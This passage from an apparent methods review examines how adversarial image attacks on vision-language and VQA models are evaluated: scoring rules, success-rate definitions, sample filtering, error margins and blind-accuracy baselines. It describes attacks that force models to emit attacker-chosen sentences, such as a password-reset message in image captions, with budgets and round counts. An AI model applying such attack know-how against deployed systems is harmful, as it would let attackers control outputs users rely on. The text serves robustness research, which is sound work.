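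The scoring partly explains this. Fox and colleagues count a reply as correct if it matches any of the ten answers, or if either text contains the other. On the couch list, a model could change its reply from "couch" to "chair" and still be counted correct. If someone had answered "snow", even "no" would count, because "snow" contains those letters. This leniency probably also explains much of the high starting score, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured 75.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B on unaltered v2 images with the usual VQA accuracy.

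Another warning sign is that Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 36.2% at 16/255. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the worst possible image at the larger budget must be at least as harmful. When accuracy rises with the budget, the search has missed more harmful images that the budget allowed. Any evaluator can easily check for such a rise.

An attack can be effective without a reference answer. *VEAttack* (2025) disturbs the image encoder's output without using the question, and it produces wrong answers in most of the examples in the paper. In one example where the attack failed, the question was about the brand of a monitor, and the attack left that detail intact.

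Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks on 8,000 VizWiz questions. One used the question that the model would have to answer, while the other used ten random questions from v2, without access to the real one.

| Answer type | Not attacked | Attack with the real question | Attack with ten random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.08 | 10.48 | 10.69 |
| Yes/no | 81.74 | 63.71 | 59.04 |
| Number | 28.10 | 8.25 | 7.78 |
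| Other | 39.14 | 8.44 | 9.54 |
| Unanswerable | 10.99 | 6.93 | 5.85 |

Knowing the question made almost no difference overall. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions also fell, so the damaged model wasn't just answering "unanswerable" to everything, which would have raised that score.

Yes/no questions kept most of their accuracy under both attacks. This may help explain why, in Malik and colleagues' results, the undefended LLaVA still scored about 26% on v2 under the one-answer attack at 8/255, but only 6.5% to 9% on TextVQA, OK-VQA and VizWiz. If LLaVA scored 64% under attack on the 38% of v2 questions that are yes/no and 8% on the rest, as in the VizWiz results, its total would be 0.38 × 64 + 0.62 × 8, or about 29%.

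That is close to the measured figure, but the calculation uses numbers from a different dataset, so the match could be a coincidence. If the calculation is roughly right, most of the accuracy that remains after a one-answer attack on v2 comes from yes/no questions. An attack towards "Maybe" should help most on those questions.

### Targets that fit the question and targets that don't

In a targeted attack, the evaluator's choice of answer can almost completely determine the result. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* with two classifiers, MCB (also used in the comparison of v1 and v2) and N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question.

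The attack limited the root-mean-square change across the image to 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, instead of limiting the largest change to any colour value. Most altered images stayed well below this, with an average under 10. It is still a loose limit compared with the budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 that later papers use.

An attack succeeded if the model gave exactly the target answer. Xu and colleagues built four test sets from the VQA benchmark:

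| Test set | Targets | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 hand-picked answers, plausible for the question but wrong for the image | 100% | 100% |
| VQA-A | 6,000 question-answer pairs, each on the same 5 images | 94.67% to 95.15% | 94.25% to 96.15% |
| VQA-B | 10 question-answer pairs, each on 5,000 images | 100% for nine pairs, 0% for one | 100% for nine pairs, 0% for one |
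| Non-Sense | Answers that belong to another type of question | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The ranges for VQA-A show the lowest and highest results among the five images. Half of the question-target pairs in VQA-A are popular, such as "What room is this?" with the target "bathroom", and half are rare. According to the supplemental material to *Fooling Vision and Language Models*, the rare targets were harder to reach, while the choice of image made little difference.

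The same pattern is clearer in VQA-B, where, for each model, nine pairs worked on all 5,000 images and one worked on none. The pair that failed on N2NMN was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target "japan". The one that failed on MCB was a question about why a girl was standing in a room with something in each hand, with the target "playing wii". Each target worked on the other model, so neither is impossible in itself.

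In Non-Sense, the target might be a colour when the question begins with "how many". With the same models and attack as before, success fell from about 95% to below 8%. An older attack, run for comparison, did slightly worse, at 6.8% and 3.8%.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior. A rough picture of how it works is to treat the model's score for an answer a as the sum of two parts:

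score(a) = contribution of the question + contribution of the image

The attack can change only the image's contribution to each answer's score. For "What animal is next to the man?", the question gives both "dog" and "horse" high scores, so a modest change in the image's contribution can turn one answer into the other. The question gives "partly" such a low score that no change within the budget can make up for it. Real models combine the question and image in more complicated ways, but a similar limit applies.

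They tried this question with the target "partly", and none of their attacks could produce it. MCB's five most probable answers for the altered image were "yes", "middle", "on wall", "left" and "background", each with a probability below 5%. None of them is an animal, so they don't fit the question. A model that resisted changes to the image would have kept giving a sensible answer.

A model that ignored its images would look perfectly secure in this kind of test. It would give the same answer however the attacker changed the image, so any attack aimed at a different answer would fail. N2NMN may be a mild case of this. The attack gave target answers lower probabilities on N2NMN than on MCB, and Xu and colleagues first described N2NMN as slightly more resilient. They later found that it used fewer distinct answers and relied more on the question, and they suggested this may be the reason.

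The high success rates also need some caution, because the model may give the target answer even without an attack. One of the popular pairs in VQA-B is "Is it raining?" with the target "no". Most photographs don't show rain, so the model probably answered "no" for many of the 5,000 images before any attack. This can't have happened in the Gold set, where the target was always wrong for the image and both models had answered correctly beforehand. For the other sets, an evaluator would want to know how often the model gives the target answer for the unaltered image.

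### Forcing exact sentences from generative models

Later researchers made generative models produce whole sentences that had nothing to do with the picture. Schlarmann and Hein did this with captioning, where OpenFlamingo is prompted only to describe the image. With ε = 4/255 and 500 rounds, the model produced "Please reset your password" for every image and a longer sentence about the side effects of vaccination for 83.80% of them. With ε = 1/255, the rates fell to 51.66% and 4.00%.

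These rates depend heavily on how long the search runs. The next table gives results for 100 images at ε = 1/255. The middle column gives the CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption resembles human captions of the same picture, so a lower score means a more damaging attack.

| Rounds | CIDEr under untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
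| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

After ten rounds the untargeted attack had already done serious damage, but the targeted attack hadn't succeeded once. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that an attacker couldn't control the model's output. The targeted attack's success rate was still rising between 1,000 and 5,000 rounds, so 83% may understate how often it can succeed.

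Schlarmann and colleagues found the same with LLaVA-1.5-7B, using six target sentences on 25 images each. At ε = 2/255, the average success rate was 59.3% after 500 rounds and 100% after 10,000. After 500 rounds, the easiest sentence had worked on all 25 images and the hardest on only 7. At ε = 4/255, the attack succeeded for every sentence and image within 500 rounds.

Their results for hardened encoders are more convincing because they used 10,000 rounds. None of the four hardened encoders produced a target sentence at an attack budget of 2/255. At 4/255, the two encoders trained with the smaller budget did so in 3.3% and 2.0% of cases, and the two trained with the larger budget never did. But Malik and colleagues, who also used 10,000 rounds, found that targeted attacks on FARE largely succeeded at 8/255, so the protection depends on the attack budget.

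These results do not necessarily overturn the finding about nonsensical targets, even though a password reminder is not a sensible description of a photograph, because the two situations differ. A request for a caption rules out far fewer replies than a question starting with "how many". A generative model also writes one word at a time, so once the attack has produced "Please reset your", the model's knowledge of language makes "password" a likely next word. The 2017 models, by contrast, were classifiers, which give each listed answer a single score.

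Budget size can't explain the difference, because the 2017 attack allowed larger changes and still mostly failed on Non-Sense. It is hard to find a repeat of that test on a current generative model that compares fitting and unfitting answers to the same questions. The privacy experiment by Bai and colleagues doesn't make this comparison, because its target, "Unknown", is a possible reply to almost any question.

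Some evaluators choose a target image instead of a target text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) pairs images at random and tries to make four open models describe the first image in each pair as if it were the second. A language model then judges whether the description fits the target image. Most pairs are unrelated, which makes the task difficult. But the target is always something a picture could show, so this test doesn't measure how a question restricts the possible answers.

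### Picking targets on the VQA benchmark

On the VQA benchmark, a useful target must be wrong according to the ten-answer list but still fit the question. Four possible targets for "What is the man sitting on?" show how these two requirements combine.

| Target | On the list | Fits the question | Result if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | Yes, three people | Yes | The attacker controls the answer, but the model still scores 0.9 |
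| chair | Yes, one person | Yes | The model scores 0.3 |
| bed | No | Yes | The model scores 0 |
| partly | No | No | The model scores 0, but the attack will probably fail |

An evaluator can take targets like "bed" from the plausible wrong options in the 2015 multiple-choice format, after checking that they aren't among the question's ten answers. The popular and random options are less suitable because many of them answer other types of question.

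Another way is to use the blind test described earlier to record the probability the attacked model assigns to each candidate target when given only the question. Reporting success separately for probable and improbable targets would show how much the language prior contributes. If the success rate is low only for improbable targets, the model's image input is probably still as easy to attack as ever.

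When a targeted attack fails, it also helps to check what the model answered instead. If it still gives the original answer, it may be robust to the attack, or the search may have been too short. Running more rounds on a small sample can help show which. If it gives another wrong answer, as MCB did with "partly", the attack has disrupted the model's answer without controlling it.

On yes/no questions, the opposite answer is almost the only target an evaluator can choose. When annotators split seven to three, switching the model from the majority answer to the minority one lowers its score on that question by only 0.1, so a targeted attack could succeed on every question of this kind and hardly change the model's accuracy.

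## Computing an attack success rate

To compute an attack success rate on the VQA benchmark, the evaluator has to choose which questions to attack and what counts as a success. A model gets some questions wrong before any attack, and the ten-answer list allows several definitions of a wrong answer. Two evaluators can therefore report very different rates for the same altered images.

### Questions the model already gets wrong

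Suppose a model answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and an attack makes 38 of those answers wrong. The attack succeeded on 50% of the questions the model originally answered correctly (38 of 76). Dividing by all 100 questions instead gives 38%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 62%, because that includes the 24 that were already wrong.

If a is the accuracy before the attack and s is the share of correct answers that the attack makes wrong, the three rates are s, a × s and 1 − a × (1 − s). They are equal only if the model answers every question correctly before the attack. The formulas assume that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

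*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the second definition. For untargeted attacks on models that locate objects in images, it reports the drop in accuracy as the success rate. Other papers report only the accuracy before and after an attack, which is enough to estimate the success rate under all three definitions.

The choice can change which defence looks best. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) compared defences for LLaVA-1.5-7B on v2 at ε = 2/255. Their defence, PDA, rewords the question several times, splits each version into simpler questions and takes a vote on the answers. TeCoA, like FARE, is a retrained version of the CLIP image encoder.

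| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the starting accuracy | Score lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 41.7 | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 9.8 | 12.5% | 31.1% |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 12.5 | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 11.7 | 13.4% | 24.6% |

TeCoA has the smallest drop by either measure, but it has the lowest accuracy of the three defences under attack because it starts from a lower score. The fifth column only approximates s, since VQA accuracy includes partial credit.

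### Attacking only questions the model gets right

Most evaluators who report a success rate first remove the questions that the model gets wrong before the attack. On the VQA benchmark, they have to decide what counts as correct when a question's answer list contains several different answers.

In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) selected 5,000 validation samples per dataset. They counted a model's answer as correct only if it had the highest VQA score on the list. If a model answered "sofa" to the couch question, that question would therefore be left out of its sample, even though the answer earns 0.9.

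A year later, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2024) used the same definition in *VQAttack* but selected questions more strictly. They chose 6,000 questions from v2 and 1,000 from TextVQA, and kept a question only if all five target models had answered it correctly. Ramesh Babu and colleagues used 1,000 samples and also required every target model to be right.

An evaluator can instead build a separate sample for each model. *MissClick* (2026) does this for two models that click on items on a screen. Of 1,272 tasks, one model got 1,071 right and the other got 1,123 right. *MissClick* then attacks each model only on the tasks that model got right.

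With separate samples, a stronger model faces attacks on harder questions as well as easy ones. If its answers to the harder questions are easier to change, attacks may succeed more often against it than against a weaker model that answered only the easy ones correctly. A shared sample avoids this problem, but its questions depend on which models are compared. Adding one weak model can remove thousands of questions and change the results for all the others.

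### How filtering changes the mix of questions

Models answer yes/no questions correctly more often than "other" questions, so keeping only the questions a model answers correctly before the attack raises the share of yes/no questions. Yes/no questions are also harder to attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP without this filter, accuracy fell from 94.29% to 71.13% on yes/no questions, a loss of about a quarter, and from 66.98% to 17.56% on "other" questions, a loss of almost three quarters. Accuracy on number questions fell by 27%.

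If these losses stand in for success rates, a filter's effect is easy to estimate. The table starts with roughly the benchmark's original mix of answer types, then keeps each type in proportion to InstructBLIP's accuracy on it. The last row is based on an invented assumption that a group of models all get 80% of yes/no, 40% of number and 35% of "other" questions right.

| Sample | Yes/no | Number | Other | Estimated success rate |
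|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 38% | 12% | 50% | 49.5% |
| One model must be right | 46% | 11% | 43% | 46.1% |
| Several models must be right | 58% | 9% | 33% | 41.2% |

For each type, the attack is equally strong in all three rows, but the overall rate differs by more than eight points. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting a rate for each type or weighting the types as they occur in the full benchmark.

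Filtering also favours questions on which people agree, since models are more likely to match the top answer to those questions. This could lower the success rate, because the model may be more confident and its answers harder to change. It could also raise the rate, because a list with fewer different answers leaves fewer ways for the answer to change and still earn credit.

Reporting results with and without the filter lets readers see its effect. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025), which studies attacks on the explanations that models give for their VQA answers, measures consistency over all explanations and again over only those that accompany correct answers.

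### Removing questions that a blank image already settles

In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) needed a different filter because their attack has the opposite aim. It starts from a black image and changes it until the model's image-processing network computes nearly the same features as for a real photograph. The result looks like noise to a person, and the attack succeeds if the model gives the same answer for it as for the photograph.

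A model that ignored the image would give the same answer for the black image as for the photograph, even without an attack. Chaturvedi and Garain therefore ran N2NMN on the black image before attacking it and discarded every question where the two answers already matched. This removed 1,707 of 5,208 questions, or almost a third. The attack succeeded on 3,049 of the remaining 3,501, or 87.1%. If they had counted the discarded questions as successes, the rate would have been 91.3%.

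The success criterion did not require the original answer to be correct, which makes sense for this attack. N2NMN scored only 61.72% on v2, and an attacker who wants to reproduce its answer for a photograph may not care whether that answer is right.

In an ordinary untargeted attack, the same filter would probably raise the success rate instead of lowering it. If a model gives the same answer for a photograph and a black image, its language prior may be enough to produce that answer, and altering the image may not change it. Removing such questions would leave the ones where the image matters. The resulting rate measures how easily an attacker can exploit the image input, while the rate on all questions measures the attack's effect on the benchmark.

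For a targeted attack, the evaluator should remove questions where the model already gives the target answer for the unaltered image.

### How many samples are enough

A success rate from a limited sample is an estimate. If p is the measured rate and n the number of samples, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 successes in 200 samples, p is 0.30 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.064. The interval runs from 23.6% to 36.4%. With 300 successes in 1,000 samples, the margin is 0.028 and the interval runs from 27.2% to 32.8%. Using five times as many samples reduces the margin by a little more than half.

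| | 200 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for a rate of 30% | 23.6% to 36.4% | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| Margin for the difference between 30% and 35%, measured on separate samples | ±9.2 points | ±4.1 points |
| Highest plausible rate if no attack succeeds | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The last row needs a different calculation, because the formula gives a margin of zero when p is 0. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of no successes in 200 attempts would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A defence that stops every attack in a test of 200 samples may therefore still fail against one or two attacks in a hundred.

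Two attacks are easier to compare when they are tested on the same questions. Suppose attack A succeeds on 300 of 1,000 questions and attack B on 350, and both succeed on 260 of them. Their results then differ on only 130 questions, 40 where only A succeeds and 90 where only B does. The 95% margin of error for the five-point difference is 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 if the attacks had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions. The evaluator has to keep each attack's result for every question to calculate the smaller margin.

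These formulas assume that the samples are independent, which is often untrue when a benchmark has several questions per image. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,600 questions, 50 on each of 32 images. If an altered image badly disrupts the model, many of the model's 50 answers about it are likely to be wrong.

The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per image and ρ measures how similar the results for the same image are. With m = 50 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 1,600 questions give about as much information as 271 independent ones. At a rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from about 2.5 points to about 6. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can repeatedly draw whole images at random, with replacement, and recalculate the rate each time to see how much it varies.

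### Five definitions of success

Once the sample is fixed, the evaluator has to decide which outcomes count as successes. There are five common rules:

- The model's answer changed.
- Its new answer is not on the ten-answer list.
- Its VQA accuracy fell.
- Its answer equals the attacker's target.
- A person or a language model judges its answer to be wrong.

In *VLATTACK*, Yin and colleagues treat the top-scored answer as the only correct one, so an attack succeeds if the model gives any other answer. They attack only questions where the model originally gave the top-scored answer, which makes this equivalent to the first rule. Ramesh Babu and colleagues also use the first rule. In *VQAttack*, Yin and colleagues use the second rule, so an attack fails if the model switches to another correct answer.

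The couch question shows how much this matters. Five people answered "couch", three "sofa", one "bench" and one "chair". Suppose four different photographs have this same answer list. The model answers "couch" for all four when they are unaltered, and gives the four answers below after an attack. Suppose also that the judge accepts synonyms and extra detail but rejects the wrong kind of furniture.

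| Rule | "sofa" | "chair" | "couch with cushions" | "bed" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| VQA accuracy fell (averaged version) | Yes, to 0.9 | Yes, to 0.3 | Yes, to 0 | Yes, to 0 | 100% |
| VQA accuracy fell (simple formula) | No | Yes, to 0.33 | Yes, to 0 | Yes, to 0 | 75% |
| The answer left the list | No | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
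| A judge calls it wrong | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |

The same four outputs give a success rate from 50% to 100%. A more lenient judge might accept "chair" because one of the ten people gave it, which would lower the rate to 25%. Fox and colleagues' matching rule accepts any reply that contains a listed answer, so it would also give 25%.

The last two rows have the same rate but differ on half of the outputs, which a comparison of the totals alone would hide. The list rule counts "couch with cushions" as a success because nobody wrote those exact words, but doesn't count "chair" because one person wrote it. The judge counts "chair" as a success but not "couch with cushions".

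Average VQA accuracy over the four outputs falls from 100% to 30%. Unlike a success rate, the average gives partial credit for "sofa" and "chair", so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether either counts as a successful attack. But it still counts "couch with cushions" and "bed" as equally wrong.

The example exaggerates the range of success rates because its outputs were chosen so that the rules would give different results. If an attack turned every answer into an unrelated word, all the rules would give 100%.

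The target rule doesn't depend on the human answers. *GhostPrompt* (2026), which alters the text prompt instead of the image, counts an attack as successful if the response matches the attacker's chosen text. Which target is easier can differ between tasks. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) tested Flamingo, a model that replies in free text, with an attack meant to work with many prompts. On general VQA prompts, the attack succeeded in 96.8% of cases when the target was "unknown" and 86.2% when it was "I am sorry". For captions, the rates were 42.0% for "unknown" and 68.9% for "I am sorry".

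### When a yes/no answer flips

On yes/no questions, the rules can give different results even when the attack reverses the answer. Suppose six people answered "no" and four answered "yes", and the attack changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes". The attack succeeded under the first rule because the answer changed. It also succeeded if "yes" was the target. But it failed under the list and accuracy rules because "yes" is on the list and earns full credit.

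The next table shows the result for different splits, assuming the model starts with the majority answer and every annotator answered "yes" or "no".

| Split | Answer changed | Answer left the list | Accuracy fell (averaged) | Accuracy fell (simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 to 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 to 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 to 3 | Yes | No | Yes, by 0.1 | No |
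| 6 to 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

In v1, either answer earns full credit on more than 13% of the yes/no questions, so an attack that reversed every yes/no answer would succeed on less than 87% of them under the accuracy rule.

The list rule has a bigger effect because a single dissenting person can make a reversed answer count as a failed attack. If nine people answered "no" and one carelessly answered "yes", changing the model's answer from "no" to "yes" counts as a failure. The attacker can then succeed only by making the model answer something other than yes or no. *VQAttack* uses this rule, so its success rates may considerably understate how often the attack reversed a yes/no answer.

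Reversing the model's answer to a contested question shows that an attacker can control the model, but not that the attacker made it say something false. Evaluators who want to measure control can use the first rule, and those who want to measure errors can leave contested questions out or report them separately.

### Checking the successes with people

*VLATTACK* includes a human check that shows how much the first rule can differ from people's judgement. Yin and colleagues took 650 of the v2 samples they had used to attack ViLT, a classifier, and showed workers the original image and question with the model's answer after the attack. Three workers rated each answer, and the majority rating was used. The table also includes SSP, an older attack that alters only the image.

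| | SSP | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic success rate | 50.36% | 78.05% |
| People: definitely wrong | 179 (27.5%) | 287 (44.2%) |
| People: not sure | 58 (8.9%) | 56 (8.6%) |
| People: definitely correct | 413 (63.5%) | 307 (47.2%) |

People also found VLATTACK more effective, but its lead shrank from 28 points to 17. They judged that fewer than half of its attacks produced a clearly wrong answer.

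If the 650 samples are typical, the automatic rule counted about 507 of them as successes and 143 as failures. People called 307 of the answers definitely correct. Even if those included all 143 failures, at least 164 must have come from attacks the rule counted as successes. So in roughly a third of the counted successes, or more, the model still gave an acceptable answer.

Rescoring the saved answers under a stricter rule would not fully correct this, because the rule also controls when the attack stops. VLATTACK first alters the image and checks the model's answer. If the answer hasn't changed, it tries changing a word in the question, and if that fails, it tries changing both the image and the question. An attack that gets "sofa" at the first stage ends there, although a few more rounds might have produced "bed". The evaluator therefore has to choose the rule before running the attack.

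Models could replace the human raters, but the choice of model would then affect the success rate. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) had four models judge the same 100 attacked captions from LLaVA. Pairs of models agreed on 90.2% of the captions on average, but all four agreed on only 82. The other 18 could count as successes or failures depending on which model judged them.

### Errors that raise or lower the rate

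For an untargeted attack meant to make the model wrong, the main errors are as follows.

| Makes the attack look stronger | Makes the attack look weaker |
|---|---|
| Counting a synonym or a longer correct answer as a failure of the model | Accepting a listed answer that is wrong for the image |
| Counting answers that were wrong before the attack | Accepting any reply that contains a listed answer |
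| Counting random changes in the model's replies | Using a judge that accepts wrong answers |
| Removing questions that the model can answer from its language prior | Keeping mostly yes/no questions |

Some of these errors can partly cancel out, as "couch with cushions" and "chair" do under the list rule. How often errors occur in each direction depends on the model and the attack, so an evaluator can't assume that the two are equally common.

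Some language models choose each word partly at random, so their answers about the same photograph can differ between runs. An evaluator can measure this variation by running the model twice on the unaltered images and calculating a "success rate" for the second run. A further run with random noise of the same size as the attack shows how many answers any small disturbance would change. If 5% of answers change without an attack, an attack success rate of 8% is only three percentage points above that baseline.

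### Comparing rates from different papers

The two papers by Yin and colleagues are unusually easy to compare directly because both tested the same four older attacks on ViLT with questions from v2. In both, the attacker had the public, pre-trained version of the model but not the version trained for VQA. DR, FDA and SSP alter only the image, while Co-Attack also alters the question.

| Attack | Success rate in *VLATTACK* | Success rate in *VQAttack* |
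|---|---|---|
| DR | 23.89% | 16.90% |
| FDA | 29.27% | 20.08% |
| Co-Attack | 35.13% | 50.12% |
| SSP | 50.36% | 61.36% |

The attacks rank in the same order, but their rates differ by 7 to 15 points. For a given set of outputs, the list rule in *VQAttack* can lower the rate but not raise it, because any answer that isn't on the list also differs from the top answer. The rule may help explain the lower rates for DR and FDA, but not the higher rates for the other two attacks. The samples or the attack settings must also have affected the results.

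Copying a rate from an earlier paper can therefore make a comparison misleading. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report success rates of 94.3% on ViLT and 91.0% on BLIP, and compare these with 78.05% and 48.78% for VLATTACK. The VLATTACK rates are identical to those in *VLATTACK*, which used a sample five times as large and a perturbation budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255. The smaller budget used by Ramesh Babu and colleagues should make an attack harder, so their method may well be stronger, but how much stronger is uncertain.

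The new method scores 80.43% on GIT, a third model, against a comparison figure of 78.82% for VLATTACK. But 78.82% matches the result that *VLATTACK* reports for OFA, a different model, so the comparison can't show that the new method beats VLATTACK on GIT.

### VQAttack's transfer results

The main experiment in *VQAttack* tests how well an attack transfers between models. The attack changes the image over many rounds to move the source model's internal representation away from the original. It also uses ChatGPT to combine the question with each correct answer in a sentence. It then hides the answer and makes it harder for the source model to fill in. Because the attack does this for every correct answer, it works towards the outcome that the success rule measures. In some rounds, it also replaces words in the question with synonyms.

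Yin and colleagues used each of five models as the source and attacked the other four. They report average success rates of 22% to 34%, depending on the source. These averages combine VQA v2 and TextVQA, so the table also gives averages for each dataset, calculated from their individual results.

| Source model | Reported average | v2 only | TextVQA only | Range over the four targets on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
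| ViLT | 22.49% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 25.72% to 30.36% |
| TCL | 34.23% | 39.5% | 28.9% | 21.80% to 58.42% |
| ALBEF | 31.88% | 37.8% | 26.0% | 21.60% to 61.32% |
| VLMO-B | 29.33% | 35.3% | 23.4% | 18.70% to 48.06% |
| VLMO-L | 25.51% | 29.3% | 21.7% | 13.08% to 37.48% |

The v2 figure for ViLT is 27.5%, the average share of cases in which the other four models gave an answer outside the set of correct answers after changes to both the image and the question. The sample contained only questions that all five models had answered with the top-scored human answer, so the attack wouldn't necessarily mislead another model on 27.5% of all v2 questions.

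The reported averages give both datasets equal weight, although the v2 sample is six times as large. *MissClick* instead adds up all successes and divides by the total number of samples. That method would give a range of about 26% to 38% for these results.

TextVQA has lower rates for every source. The filter could partly explain this, because questions about writing that all five models answer correctly may be unusually easy. The rates alone don't show whether the attack is also less effective on questions about writing.

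The choice of targets matters even more. With TCL as the source, the attack succeeded on 58.42% of the v2 samples against ALBEF but only 21.80% against ViLT. Every source that attacked ViLT had its lowest v2 success rate against it. ViLT's average as a source is still the lowest of the five, even though it excludes this difficult target because no model attacks itself in this experiment.

When Yin and colleagues attacked the VQA version of the source model itself, the success rate on v2 rose to between 61.60% and 79.00%. They selected questions and defined success in the same way as before, so the increase reflects how much the attacker knew about the target.

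They also conclude that larger models are more robust, because VLMO-L, the larger version of VLMO-B, had a lower average. That average measures how well each model served as a source, so their results for the two models as targets are better evidence. With TCL as the source, the attack succeeded on 47.48% of the v2 samples against VLMO-B and 30.46% against VLMO-L.

In the other results against VLMO-L, the v2 rates for six of the seven attacks compared are identical to two decimal places whether the source is ViLT or ALBEF. VQAttack's rate, for example, is 25.98% with both. This is very unlikely for attacks built on two different models, so one set of figures may be a copying error, which would also affect one of the averages above.

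## Interpreting the accuracy that remains after an image attack

Papers that report accuracy under attack don't have to define what counts as a successful attack, but readers still have to work out what the remaining accuracy means. A model that scores 30% on v2 after an attack may still be using some information from the images, or it may be guessing from the questions.

An attack that only destroyed the visual information would leave a model near its blind accuracy, the score it gets from the questions alone. On v2, that is well above zero. Always answering "yes" scores 24% to 26%, and Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scores 44.26%.

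### Attacked accuracy above, near and below blind accuracy

A model under attack that still scores clearly above its blind accuracy is getting useful information from the images. Zhang and colleagues used four versions of InstructBLIP to create altered images and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on them. Its score on VQA v2 fell from 78.32% to between 63.86% and 68.76%. Those scores are still about 20 points above the question-only model's, so LLaVA was almost certainly still using the images. However, attackers with full access to LLaVA have brought its score down to 0, so this result doesn't show that it resists attacks in general.

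A score near blind accuracy can result from an attack that makes every image useless to the model, or from one that works on some images and fails on others. Suppose a model scores 75% with images and 45% without. An attack that ruins 30 of every 75 correct answers also lowers the score to 45%, although the model can still use many of the images. Individual answers can help separate the two cases. If the images have become useless, most answers under attack should match the ones the model gives without an image, including the wrong ones.

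If accuracy falls below blind accuracy, the attack has usually done more than hide the picture. It may have made the model detect a bed instead of a couch and answer "bed", when a model that couldn't see the couch might still have guessed "couch". Or it may have made the model produce text that exact matching rejects.

Many evaluators attack each question several times and keep the worst result, which can also push the score below blind accuracy. If a model with no usable visual information guessed correctly 45% of the time, independently on each attempt, it would get 20% of the questions right on both of two attempts and 9% right on all of three. Real guesses vary much less between attempts because the question stays the same, so the effect is probably much smaller.

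### A ratio for reading the remaining accuracy

One way to put these scores on a common scale is to ask how much of the benefit from the image has survived:

(attacked − blind) / (clean − blind)

Here "clean" means the accuracy on unaltered images. The ratio is only a reading aid, not an established measure. The values below are for a model with a clean accuracy of 75% and a blind accuracy of 45%.

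| Attacked accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 1 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.5 |
| 45% | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 40% | −0.5 |
| 0% | 0% | −1.5 |

At 60%, the model has kept four fifths of its accuracy but only half of what the image contributed.

Zhang and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP on v2 show why it helps to calculate the ratio for each answer type. Zhang and colleagues don't report a blind score, so the table uses the scores of Goyal and colleagues' question-only model. InstructBLIP's own blind accuracy could be quite different.

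| Questions | Clean | Attacked | Question-only model | Share of clean accuracy kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.00 | 42.41 | 44.26 | 54% | −0.05 |
| Yes/no | 94.29 | 71.13 | 67.01 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Number | 69.68 | 50.59 | 31.55 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Other | 66.98 | 17.56 | 27.37 | 26% | −0.25 |

After the attack, the model keeps almost the same share of its accuracy on yes/no and number questions. But guessing could account for most of what remains on yes/no questions, whereas about half the benefit of the image seems to have survived on number questions. The overall ratio of −0.05 suggests that the attack left the model answering as if it had no image, which doesn't describe any of the three question types well. The sample is also unusual, because the 32 images come from the roughly 50 in the validation set that have at least 50 questions each.

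The ratio has other weaknesses:

- It is useless when the image hardly matters. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the image added 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions. With a benefit of 1.2 points, a one-point fluctuation in the attacked score moves the ratio by 0.83.
- It is imprecise for small samples. With 500 questions and scores of 75%, 60% and 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 if the three errors are independent, so a ratio of 0.5 could be anything from 0.33 to 0.67.
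- Negative values are hard to compare. Two models that both score 15 points below their blind accuracy get −0.5 and −0.75 if the image is worth 30 points to one and 20 to the other. Below zero, the plain difference in points is easier to interpret.
- It inherits any error in the blind score. LLaVA's weakness on text-only questions, which *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* measured, could make a blind score obtained without any image too low and the ratio too high.

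Correcting for blind accuracy makes little difference on some newer benchmarks. The six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* score between 1% and 9% without the image on every version of the questions. If blind accuracy is 7% and an attack reduces accuracy from 60% to 30%, the corrected ratio is (30 − 7)/(60 − 7) = 0.43, close to the uncorrected 0.50.

### What hardened encoders preserve

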